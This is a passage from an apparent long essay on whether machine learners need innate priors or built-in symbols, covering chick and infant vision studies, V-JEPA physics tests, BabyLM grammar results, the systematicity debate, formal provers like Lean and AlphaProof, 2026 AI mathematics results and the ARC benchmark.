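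The researchers then built the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual chick around it, recording 80,000 images from its viewpoint. They trained vision transformers on these images by the same method of linking images close together in time. Transformers with at least three layers did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks scored 7.3 percentage points higher than the transformers, so convolution's built-in assumptions helped but were not necessary.

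At ten images a second, 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of visual experience, although the networks were trained on them 100 times. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system may process 430,000 images in its first day. On these figures, the transformer didn't need more visual experience than the chick.

However, the networks had help from labels, which the chicks never received. To turn the networks' representations into choices, the researchers trained a final layer on labelled images of both objects, usually from 11 of the 12 ranges of view. The networks still matched the chicks when the final layer had labels for only one range, and they scored above chance with no labels at all. So at least for recognising an object from a new angle, a machine can learn from a similar amount of data what an animal learns. But the experiment didn't test object permanence.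 A transformer trained in the teleporting world might well learn to predict teleportation, and then it would differ from a chick in exactly the way nativists expect.

### Learning physics from video

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested a network the way infants are tested. The network, V-JEPA, applies LeCun's joint-embedding design to videos with parts hidden. The researchers showed it pairs of videos that differed only in whether something impossible happened, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing. They measured its surprise as the distance between the representation it predicted and the one it computed from the actual video.

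V-JEPA made larger prediction errors on the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one benchmark, 66% on a second and 62% on a third, where guessing would give 50%. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the video length that gave the best result for each property. A network that predicted pixels and two large language models that could process video did little better than an untrained network. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire intuitive physics without innate core knowledge.

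That conclusion is fair for only some of the physics. The network did well on tests of whether objects persist and keep their shape, but was close to chance on collisions and on solidity, the principle that objects can't pass through each other, which is central to core knowledge. The researchers suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, that the three- to four-second clips may be too short, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

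A smaller V-JEPA still scored over 70% on every property in the easiest benchmark after training on only 128 hours of unique video, which is less visual experience than an infant has had by the age of three months. But training continued until the network had processed the equivalent of 30 years of video, so it went through each hour about 2,000 times.

The result also depended on the test. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) used a newer benchmark with moving cameras, shadows and more natural scenes. The network trained on 128 hours of video scored 54%, while people scored 96%. To test whether the kind of video was the problem, Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA on 472 hours of recordings from cameras on the heads of three young children. It scored 50%, exactly chance. A larger version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of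 video scored 52%.

Training on more video didn't help these networks, and neither did training on video closer to what a child sees, which is some evidence that they lacked something else. Su and colleagues suspect that it is information about the learner's own movements, which would be experience rather than innate knowledge. They also note that 472 hours is far less than a child sees. The experiment is evidence against the idea that this architecture can learn a child's understanding of physics from a child's view alone, but we can't tell from it whether children have innate knowledge or a better way of learning.

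### What players bring to a game

Adults bring a lifetime of knowledge to any new task. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an enemy, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it in several ways without changing the rules or the solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

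| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks replace the key, door, enemy and other objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 minutes |
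| Coloured blocks everywhere, so objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original, and moved almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers more than doubled the pay. General assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players lost more time when they couldn't tell what was an object, or couldn't assume that similar things behave alike, than when they couldn't recognise a key.

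A reinforcement learner played a simpler game with the same kinds of changes. Hiding the objects or their meanings made no difference, because it had no prior knowledge of them. But it took nearly twice as many actions when similar things looked different, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the assumptions built into its convolutional network.

These results explain part of the gap in sample efficiency, but probably not all of it. In a small game that both could finish, people needed about 3,000 actions and the program about 4 million. When the researchers redrew that game to hide its meaning, people needed 6,500, still about 600 times fewer than the program. The players could still use other knowledge, such as how gravity works and what the arrow keys usually do.

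The experiment also can't show which of these priors are innate, and some, such as knowing what keys do, must be learned. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants show the most useful priors earliest. Infants have a basic notion of objects at around two months, but don't know what particular things are for until much later. This order fits core knowledge, but it also fits a learner that picks up the most useful knowledge first. Prior knowledge can hurt performance too. In another game, players headed straight for a princess and missed hidden rewards, while a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much.

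In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues pointed to how quickly people learn video games as a reason to give machines similar knowledge. One of their examples was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. DeepMind's program practised for 924 hours, about 500 times as long as the professional player it competed with, and still did much worse. Lake and his colleagues proposed that machines should start with intuitive physics, an understanding of how objects move, and intuitive psychology, an understanding of what agents want.

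Intuitive physics might work like the physics engine in a video game, an idea that Spelke also finds useful. The engine records each object's rough shape, mass, position and motion, and calculates where everything will be a moment later. It can predict where a hidden ball will come out, and it can also be run backwards to work out from a collision how heavy an object was. Lake and colleagues left open whether children are born with such a model or learn it early, but they claimed that it has to be in place for learning to be as fast as a person's.

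Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built an agent on these lines in 2021. They built in the assumptions that a game consists of objects of different kinds, that rules determine what happens when two objects touch, and that some outcomes count as winning. The agent looked for the rules that best explained what it had seen, chose goals that would reveal more about them, and planned its moves using the rules it had found so far. On 90 simple games, it learned roughly as quickly as people did, usually within minutes, while standard deep reinforcement learners needed far more practice.

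This is the strongest evidence that built-in concepts can close the gap in sample efficiency on a whole family of tasks. But the concepts suited these tasks unusually well, because the agent received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described the rules in much the same language the designers had used to write the games. The real world doesn't provide such a list. The result therefore shows how much the right prior helps, but leaves open how a person or a brain would get a prior that suited everything else.

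### The poverty of the stimulus

In language, the main argument for innate knowledge is Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus. English-speaking children who hear "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that a question moves the first "is" to the front, or that it moves the "is" of the main clause. Both rules work for simple sentences, but for "The dog that is barking is hungry", the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" In a 1987 experiment by Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama, children aged three to five did not make this mistake with such sentences, though they made various others.

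*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) sets out the general form of the argument. The language children hear is limited and noisy, and leaves many possible rules open, yet children reliably arrive at the right ones. It is hard to see how a general-purpose learner could do this, so children must have innate biases specific to language.

Like every other learner, children need some inductive bias, but that bias might not be specific to language, so the argument's last step is weak. Critics also dispute how poor the input is, since children may hear more of the revealing sentences than Chomsky supposed.

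The BabyLM challenge tests what a network can learn from a realistic amount of language. Competitors train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words, and the models then take tests that focus largely on grammar (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). One test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

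The winner in 2024, out of 31 entries, combined next-token prediction with filling in hidden words. It chose the grammatical sentence about 81% of the time after training on 10 million words and about 86% after 100 million. On a test of basic knowledge about the physical and social world, it scored only about 58% even after 100 million words, where guessing would give 50%. A childhood's worth of words therefore seems to be enough for a general learner to pick up much of English grammar, but not the common sense that children have. The challenge limits the number of training words but not the amount of computation, and entries that used more computation tended to do better.

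A model can also score well on average and still fail on the cases the argument is about. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on transcripts of speech to children. The networks learned the statistics of the text well, but when they formed questions from sentences like the one about the barking dog, their answers fitted the wrong rule better than the right one. So these networks lacked some bias, or some kind of experience, that children have. Transcripts, for instance, leave out everything a child sees while listening.

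English might also happen to suit the networks. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues announce a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese. It will better test whether one general learner can learn different languages as children do.

### Languages that nobody speaks

Chomsky's second objection to using language models as evidence is that they learn impossible languages, with rules no human language has, as easily as real ones, so we can learn nothing about people from their success with English. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered the 100 million words from BabyLM by shuffling the words of each sentence at random, rearranging them by a fixed rule, reversing them, or moving the marker for a verb's ending four words further along. They trained small GPT-2 networks on each version,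 and the networks learned ordinary English most efficiently.

Critics weren't convinced. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the networks learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and argues that the hard ones were simply more complex or more random. This is a good objection to the evidence from random shuffling, which raises the entropy of the text, so even a perfect learner would have a higher loss. Reversing a text leaves its entropy the same, which makes it a much fairer comparison, and changes that preserve entropy produced only small differences. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also argues that language models fail to separate possible from impossible languages.

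It is less clear that people would do any better. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), whose authors include some of Kallini's collaborators, cites a 2003 experiment in which adults learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as well as real Italian. Children may differ from adults, but *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) notes that raising a child on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, so we can't directly check the main premise of Chomsky's objection.

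The networks' preference for English is real but modest, and it probably comes from a general assumption that nearby words are related, which is useful for many kinds of data. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* concludes that language models are evidence against the view that innate biases must be strict rules specific to language, but not against innate biases in general. That seems right, but children could still have language-specific biases. A network that can learn much of a language with general biases shows only that specific ones aren't necessary for learning that much.

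### Passing on a prior by training

If a network does need a particular bias, an engineer doesn't have to write it into the architecture. In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths gave a network a bias by training it first on many artificial languages. They started with a Bayesian model, which states explicitly how probable each possible language is before the learner has seen any examples. It favours languages that need only a short description, built from simple operations such as repetition and nesting. They then transferred this preference to an LSTM:

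1. The Bayesian model generates an artificial language at random, so the languages it considers likely come up often.
2. A copy of the network trains on a few examples from this language.
3. The researchers test the copy on new examples from the same language.
4. They adjust the original network's starting weights so that a copy would make fewer errors after the same brief training.
5. They repeat this with thousands of languages.

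The network's starting weights make it quick to learn the kinds of language to which the Bayesian model assigns higher probability, but they don't encode any one language. The network could learn new artificial languages from a handful of examples about as well as the Bayesian model, and much faster. Unlike the Bayesian model, it could also learn from millions of words of real speech to children, where it did slightly better than the same network with ordinary starting weights.

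That small improvement isn't surprising, because the artificial languages had no meanings and very simple grammars. The automata described earlier gave little lasting advantage either. But McCoy and Griffiths's method lets researchers test claims about innate knowledge one at a time, because two networks can have the same architecture, objective and later experience, and differ only in the prior they start with.

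Researchers could also test built-in knowledge outside language. They could train a network's starting weights on thousands of simple worlds in which objects persist and can't pass through one another, and then show it video from a child's head camera. If it learned to expect solid objects after a few hundred hours, while an ordinary network needed millions, that would be good evidence that such a prior can explain how infants learn so fast. If the ordinary network never learned it at all, that would cast serious doubt on the simple-recipe claim.

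## Does reasoning need built-in symbols?

Expecting objects to be solid helps a learner with one part of the world. Some researchers think a general reasoner also needs built-in machinery that applies rules to symbols, whatever the subject.

A symbol system can store "John loves Mary" as a pattern, X loves Y, with a record that X is John and Y is Mary. X and Y are variables, or placeholders for anything of the right kind, and binding means giving a variable its value. Swapping the two values gives "Mary loves John", which has the same words but a different meaning. Both sentences are compositional, because their meaning depends only on what the parts mean and how they combine. That is why someone who hears "Zorb loves Mary" knows who loves whom, even if they have never heard of Zorb.

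### How a network can lose track of who loves whom

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn give an example of how binding can go wrong. Suppose a network has one unit for each person in each role and one for each verb. The thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally switches on six units: John and Bill as the ones acting, Mary and Sally as the ones acted on, and the verbs "loves" and "hates". The thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary switches on the same six, so the network represents both thoughts the same way.

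A designer could add a unit for every complete combination, but the number of units would grow too quickly. With 1,000 names and 100 verbs, "X verb Y" has 1,000 × 100 × 1,000 = 100 million versions, although the vocabulary has only 1,100 words. The approach is unworkable for longer sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate that English has about as many twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

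### The systematicity argument

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, used such problems to argue that the mind can't be a neural network, at least at the level where psychologists describe thinking. Their main argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. A tourist with a phrase book might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their native language like that.
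2. Systematicity needs an explanation. A designer could make sure that a network with one of these thoughts always has the other, but a theory of the mind has to explain how nature does this.
3. Symbol systems explain it. The two thoughts have the same parts in different positions, and each part keeps its meaning, so a system that can form one thought can form the other.
4. Networks don't explain it. A network can have a unit for one thought and none for the other, and nothing about networks in general rules this out.
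5. A network could run a symbol system, as a computer chip does. But then the symbols would explain the systematicity, and the network would only be the hardware.

McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents the last two steps as a dilemma. If networks can't explain systematicity, they are an inadequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a symbol system, they are not an alternative to symbol systems.

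The first two steps are hard to deny. The third is weaker than it looks. As the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has argued, a programmer can easily write rules that accept "John loves the girl" and reject "the girl loves John". Symbols make systematic thought possible, but systematic thought also requires the right rules.

The fourth step assumes that a network gives each thought its own unit. But a transformer represents each token in a sentence as a list of numbers, and "John" starts with the same list wherever it appears, apart from any information about its position, so the network can reuse the parts. Training also favors reuse, since learning about John once takes fewer weights than learning about him separately in every position. This could be the mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but only if training works this way. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reports that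 researchers had already offered many networks in answer to their challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether the networks met it.

### Copying odd numbers

Marcus, who defends inborn structure, tested whether a network could learn the very simple rule of copying its input. In *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), an ordinary layered network is trained on binary numbers such as 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. All the examples are even, so they end in 0. People shown these examples copy 1111 as 1111, but the network typically outputs 1110.

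The last input was 0 in every example, so the connections from it never changed, like the fifth weight in the five-input network. The network also learned to always give 0 as the last output. A person seems to learn a rule with a variable, "the output is x if the input is x", and applies it to every digit.

But the network's failure depends on how it receives the number. The one-weight network that continued 2, 4, 6, 8 would receive these examples as the quantities 2, 8, 10 and 4, learn a weight of 1, and copy odd numbers perfectly. A network that used the same weights for every digit, as convolution does for every part of an image, could also succeed. Neither network contains an explicit rule, though Marcus could fairly reply that a designer had to choose an architecture that suited the task.

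Marcus proposes a hybrid system that combines deep learning with older methods from artificial intelligence. It would have a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, and procedures for reasoning with that knowledge. It would also keep cognitive models, which are internal records of what exists, what properties things have and how they relate. He thinks the language model GPT-2 lacked such records. He gave it a story about six frogs on a log, in which two leave and three join. GPT-2 had learned that a number should come next, but it produced seventeen instead of seven.

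Marcus also replies to Sutton's argument for search and learning, saying that the successes Sutton cites came from closed problems such as Go and speech recognition, while understanding a news story or repairing a damaged spacecraft can require knowledge of almost anything. He predicts that AI systems without detailed internal models will "forever resemble GPT-2".

Today's language models can count the frogs without a hand-built model of logs and frogs. So Marcus was wrong if he meant that engineers must build in such a model. He could still be right that reasoning requires one, if training has produced it inside the network.

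### New combinations of known commands

The best-known behavioural test of the systematicity argument comes from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. In 2018, they trained recurrent networks to turn simple commands into actions, so that "jump twice" became two jumps. When the test commands were a random sample of all the possible ones, the networks were over 99% accurate. In another experiment, the training data included many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left", but "jump" appeared only on its own. The networks correctly carried out only about 1% of the new combinations with "jump". They also did badly on commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training.

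Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this kind of gap. A child who knows what "twice" means and learns a verb for a new action can immediately do that action twice.

Lake and Baroni reported a very different result in 2023, after changing the network's experience. They trained a small, standard transformer on many thousands of short tasks, each with its own invented language. In a given task, one nonsense word might mean a red dot and another might mean "repeat three times". The network saw a few examples and then had to interpret new phrases. Memorising the meanings was useless because they changed from task to task, so the network had to learn to work out meanings and combine them.

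People who took a test of this kind were right about 81% of the time, and the network about 82%. The network also made similar mistakes, partly because its training included mistakes that people typically make. It could now handle new combinations with "jump" almost perfectly.

The architecture had no symbolic component, so the result is strong evidence that a network can learn this kind of systematicity. But Lake and Baroni put symbolic structure into the data by generating the training tasks with a program that had explicit rules and variables. McCoy and Griffiths similarly gave a network a prior by training it on artificial languages. Ordinary text may provide similar practice without being designed to, because documents constantly introduce new names and terms and then use them in new sentences.

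The trained network still failed completely on the longest commands. A program that had the rule would apply it to commands of any length. Many later failures of neural networks also involve length. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple researchers reported that reasoning models could solve the puzzle with few disks but nearly always failed with ten, even when the prompt contained the procedure.

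The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish without a mistake only 36% of the time, so a failure doesn't show that it lacks the rule. Later in 2025, another team got a small language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. They called the model separately for each move, and a program took a vote among several answers, which corrected occasional errors before they could spread. This suggests the earlier failures came largely from small errors adding up, which happens to people too.

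Other failures concern binding itself. For example, Merrill and colleagues' transformers failed to track variables that repeatedly swapped values. The recurrent layer that fixed this had to suit the task, but it is very different from the symbolic machinery Marcus had in mind.

### Variables inside a language model

If a network reasons systematically, researchers can look inside it for something that works like a variable. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it continues patterns of arbitrary words. For example, after "la ti la, gu ro gu, be mo", the next word should be "be". The rule is A B A, and no memory of these particular words would help. The model solves such problems in three stages, each of which relies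 on a different set of attention heads (the separate units that do the looking up within an attention layer):

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads replace each word with a variable, according to how it relates to the others. "La", "gu" and "be" all become A, and "ti", "ro" and "mo" become B.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of variables. The earlier groups went A B A, so after A B comes A.
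3. In the late layers, retrieval heads find the word that A stands for in the current group, which is "be", and the model outputs it.

To find these heads, the team copied a head's output from one prompt into the model's processing of another prompt that followed a different rule. They then checked whether the answer changed as it should if the head carried a variable. This test gives much stronger evidence than a correlation between a head's activity and the right answer.

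Nobody designed these heads. Llama3-70B learned mainly by predicting text, and its transformer architecture provides attention but no variables. Attention suits what these heads do, because it can copy a word from earlier in the text almost unchanged. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes another example, in which models doing multi-digit arithmetic develop internal states that behave like discrete values.

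Yang and colleagues think their results suggest a way to resolve the debate between symbolic and neural approaches, because reasoning in networks seems to depend on symbolic mechanisms that emerge in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn could claim this as a victory, since by their fifth step the network would only be implementing symbols. That is a reasonable reading of how reasoning works, but the recipe question is about where the mechanism comes from. Here it came from a general architecture, a prediction objective and a lot of text. The result therefore supports the view that some reasoning uses symbols and that nobody has to build them in.

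The learned variables may also be less exact than a programmer's. Attention gives every earlier word some weight, so a wrong word can interfere with the right one, whereas a program that looks up x gets only the value of x. Repeating a pattern of three words is also a very small part of reasoning, and we don't know whether the same heads help a model follow a long legal argument.

### Symbols outside the network

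A network can also write symbols down. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network couldn't support an expandable memory, because adding memory would mean adding units, which changes the wiring, whereas a symbol-processing computer can run the same program with more tape. This was a good objection to the networks of 1988, but a transformer gets more memory whenever its text gets longer, without any change to its weights. It can write "x = 7" and read it back a thousand tokens later, so part of the symbol system is in the text, just as part of it is on paper when a person does long division.

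The network can also pass a program to an interpreter, which runs it exactly. A few lines of code solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. In a July 2025 essay, Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated hybrid systems, because both did better when they used such tools.

Marcus is right that these systems are hybrids in a plain sense, and exact calculation does help them. But people use calculators too, and that doesn't show that the brain has one built in. Three claims should be kept separate: that designers must build symbolic machinery into a network, that a network must develop it during training, and that a network needs symbolic tools. If support for any one of these counts as vindicating Marcus, it is hard to imagine a result that would prove him wrong.

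### Provers with a symbolic engine

Mathematics is a good place to separate these claims because a proof requires long chains of exact reasoning that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one. The most common proof checker in this work is Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

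Early systems relied on symbolic components throughout their search for a proof. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* (2022) describes a neural prover built for the Lean proof assistant that solved high-school competition problems. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) joined a language model to a hand-built engine that draws every conclusion it can from a diagram. Suppose a triangle has equal sides AB and AC, and the system must prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If the engine gets stuck, the language model might propose adding D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then deduce that triangles ABD and ACD match on all three sides, so the angles at B and C are equal.

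On 30 olympiad geometry problems, the engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the language model. This is a clear success for Marcus's kind of hybrid. According to the digest *AI for Mathematics*, the system's successor, AlphaGeometry 2, reached the level of gold medallists in olympiad geometry.

AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, used the proof assistant Lean as its environment. A network proposed steps in a formal proof, and Lean accepted or rejected them during the search. Lean's checks also provided the reward, and successful proofs became training data. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems after people had translated them into Lean, though it took up to three days.

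A year later, a general model from OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the olympiad while writing its proofs in ordinary language. A contributor to the Lean community's forum noted that it used no formal environment (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025).

### What the checker did in 2026

General models then moved on to open research problems. One, posed by Paul Erdős in 1946, is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved the central conjecture about this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot.

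The clearest account of what the tools did comes from OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can. The work went roughly as follows:

1. Groups of agents, all running the same internal model, received different versions of the problem. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
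2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution.
3. Another OpenAI program, Codex, collected the most useful ideas from each group, and people passed them on to the others.
4. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the first agents had started.
5. GPT-6 Astra, a different model, translated the proof into Lean and verified it, which took another 17 hours.

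OpenAI reports using Lean in a separate stage after the search, whereas AlphaProof needed it at every step. The agents could run code, which is a symbolic tool, but OpenAI doesn't say how much this helped or whether any of the code was Lean. The agents also wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, so a great deal of their reasoning used written symbols.

The proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, followed the same order. The model produced the proof on October 18, and the Lean version was ready the next day. According to Yang Liang's report for DoNews (2026), the key step was a new auxiliary equation. A checker can test such an equation but can't suggest one. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data", which experts still have to turn into understanding.

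On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 other open problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof in Lean, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalised results could have issues. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs and repair 14 others.

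A checker may still have helped train these models. Reasoning models learn from automatic checks, which Lean can provide. ByteDance's BFS-Prover, described in the digest of AI mathematics, learned from Lean's feedback on its attempts. OpenAI has not published the training data for its internal models, so we can't tell how much of their skill came from formal proofs. If a checker did help train them, the symbolic component would belong to the training objective rather than to the finished reasoner.

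With that reservation, the 2026 proofs are very strong evidence that advanced reasoning doesn't require a hand-built symbolic engine inside the network, but much weaker evidence that it needs no symbolic tools. OpenAI could test whether such tools are needed by giving the same model new problems with and without the ability to run code, and the same amount of computation each time. The unit distance result suggests that a model can sometimes succeed using text alone.

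### What a checker adds

Checking matters most when a system can produce arguments faster than people can read them. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, and *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Automatic translation of proofs into Lean was also unreliable at the time. In May, Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the results were full of errors.

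By September, a group of Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. In November, Anthropic's researchers announced that the same work now took 30 hours. A model that can formalise its own arguments this quickly can check them during a search as well as afterwards, so the division of labour in the Navier–Stokes work may not last.

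Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. For one of October's results in number theory, Leech and colleagues note that the statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, which leaves little room for a mistake. People also have to check how much of a paper the formal proof covers. In December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many counterexamples, which goes beyond that formal proof.

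Human mathematicians also rely on external checks. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, took them many years and tens of thousands of pages. When the startup Axiom Math formalised the proof in 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The mathematicians had reached the right result without error-free symbolic reasoning of their own, so a machine shouldn't need a built-in symbol system of that kind to do mathematics either.

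## What do tests on unfamiliar problems show?

A model trained on most published mathematics can apply a great deal of prior knowledge to any new theorem, so we can't tell from a proof alone how well it can learn. A test of learning has to account for the system's prior knowledge.

### Allowing for a head start

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet offers the rival to Legg and Hutter's definition, defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. He argues that designers can give a program any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Skill at chess is a sign of wider abilities in a person, who had to learn the game, but not in a program like Deep Blue.

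In simplified form, Chollet's measure is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of the solution that the system had before any practice. Experience is the relevant information that practice offered, measured on the same scale. Information counts again each time the system fails to take it in. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the simplest perfect answer to the practice problems leaves out.

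Suppose a system practises driving only on dry roads but must then drive in any weather. If the shortest program for driving in any weather is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest program for dry roads supplies 700 of those bits, the generalisation difficulty is 0.3, the fraction still missing.

Systems A and B both learn to drive perfectly, so each has a skill of 1. A started with a fifth of the solution (0.2) and its practice offered another half (0.5), so its score is 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. B started with 0.6 but needed the same lessons many times, which brought its total experience to 1.5. Its score is 0.3 / 2.1 = 0.14. The two would score equally on a driving test, but A is three times as intelligent on Chollet's measure.

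Like Legg and Hutter's Υ, this measure can't be calculated exactly, so Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that come with very few examples and require only knowledge that nearly everyone has.

### Green lines and yellow areas

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black area enclosed by the lines has turned yellow, while areas with a gap in the border have stayed black.

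To solve this, a person has to see touching green cells as one object and tell inside from outside. The puzzles assume priors like these, which Chollet took from the theory of core knowledge. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, lists them as objects, basic geometry, basic physics and agents with goals. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and about five minutes in its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

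### From zero to 91%

Larger language models made little progress on these puzzles at first. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

Other methods did better. The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with program search. The computer tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, until one reproduced all the examples. In 2024, test-time training raised the best competition score to 53.5%. This method adjusts a network's weights using the new puzzle's examples, usually with rotated and recoloured copies, before the network answers.

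In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles, so some of its advantage over GPT-4o may come from that training.

ARC-AGI-2 was much harder. A team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with a score of 24%, combining test-time training with a large supply of artificial puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the cost as 20 cents a puzzle. A year later, the best score was 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Yi-Chia Chen achieved it, competing as Fields Model, and three other teams also passed the grand prize threshold of 85%.

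ARC Prize's rules required entries to run without internet access, so they couldn't use the strongest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one top-ranked system, which ran an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four modest chips. Several agents separately wrote and tested programs to solve a puzzle, and another agent inspected and revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

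Program search can also work without a neural network. Case and Danger built a purely symbolic system (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*) that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with NVIDIA's network from the year before, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. Symbolic search clearly helps here, but the much higher scores of 2026 came after language models became good enough to write the programs themselves.

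### Knowledge hidden in the grid

Some very small networks also did well. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only about 7 million parameters, keeps a draft answer and a separate internal state. It applies the same network repeatedly to update the state and then the draft, and training pushes each draft towards the correct answer. ARC Prize reports that it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which trains separately on each puzzle and uses no other data, solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

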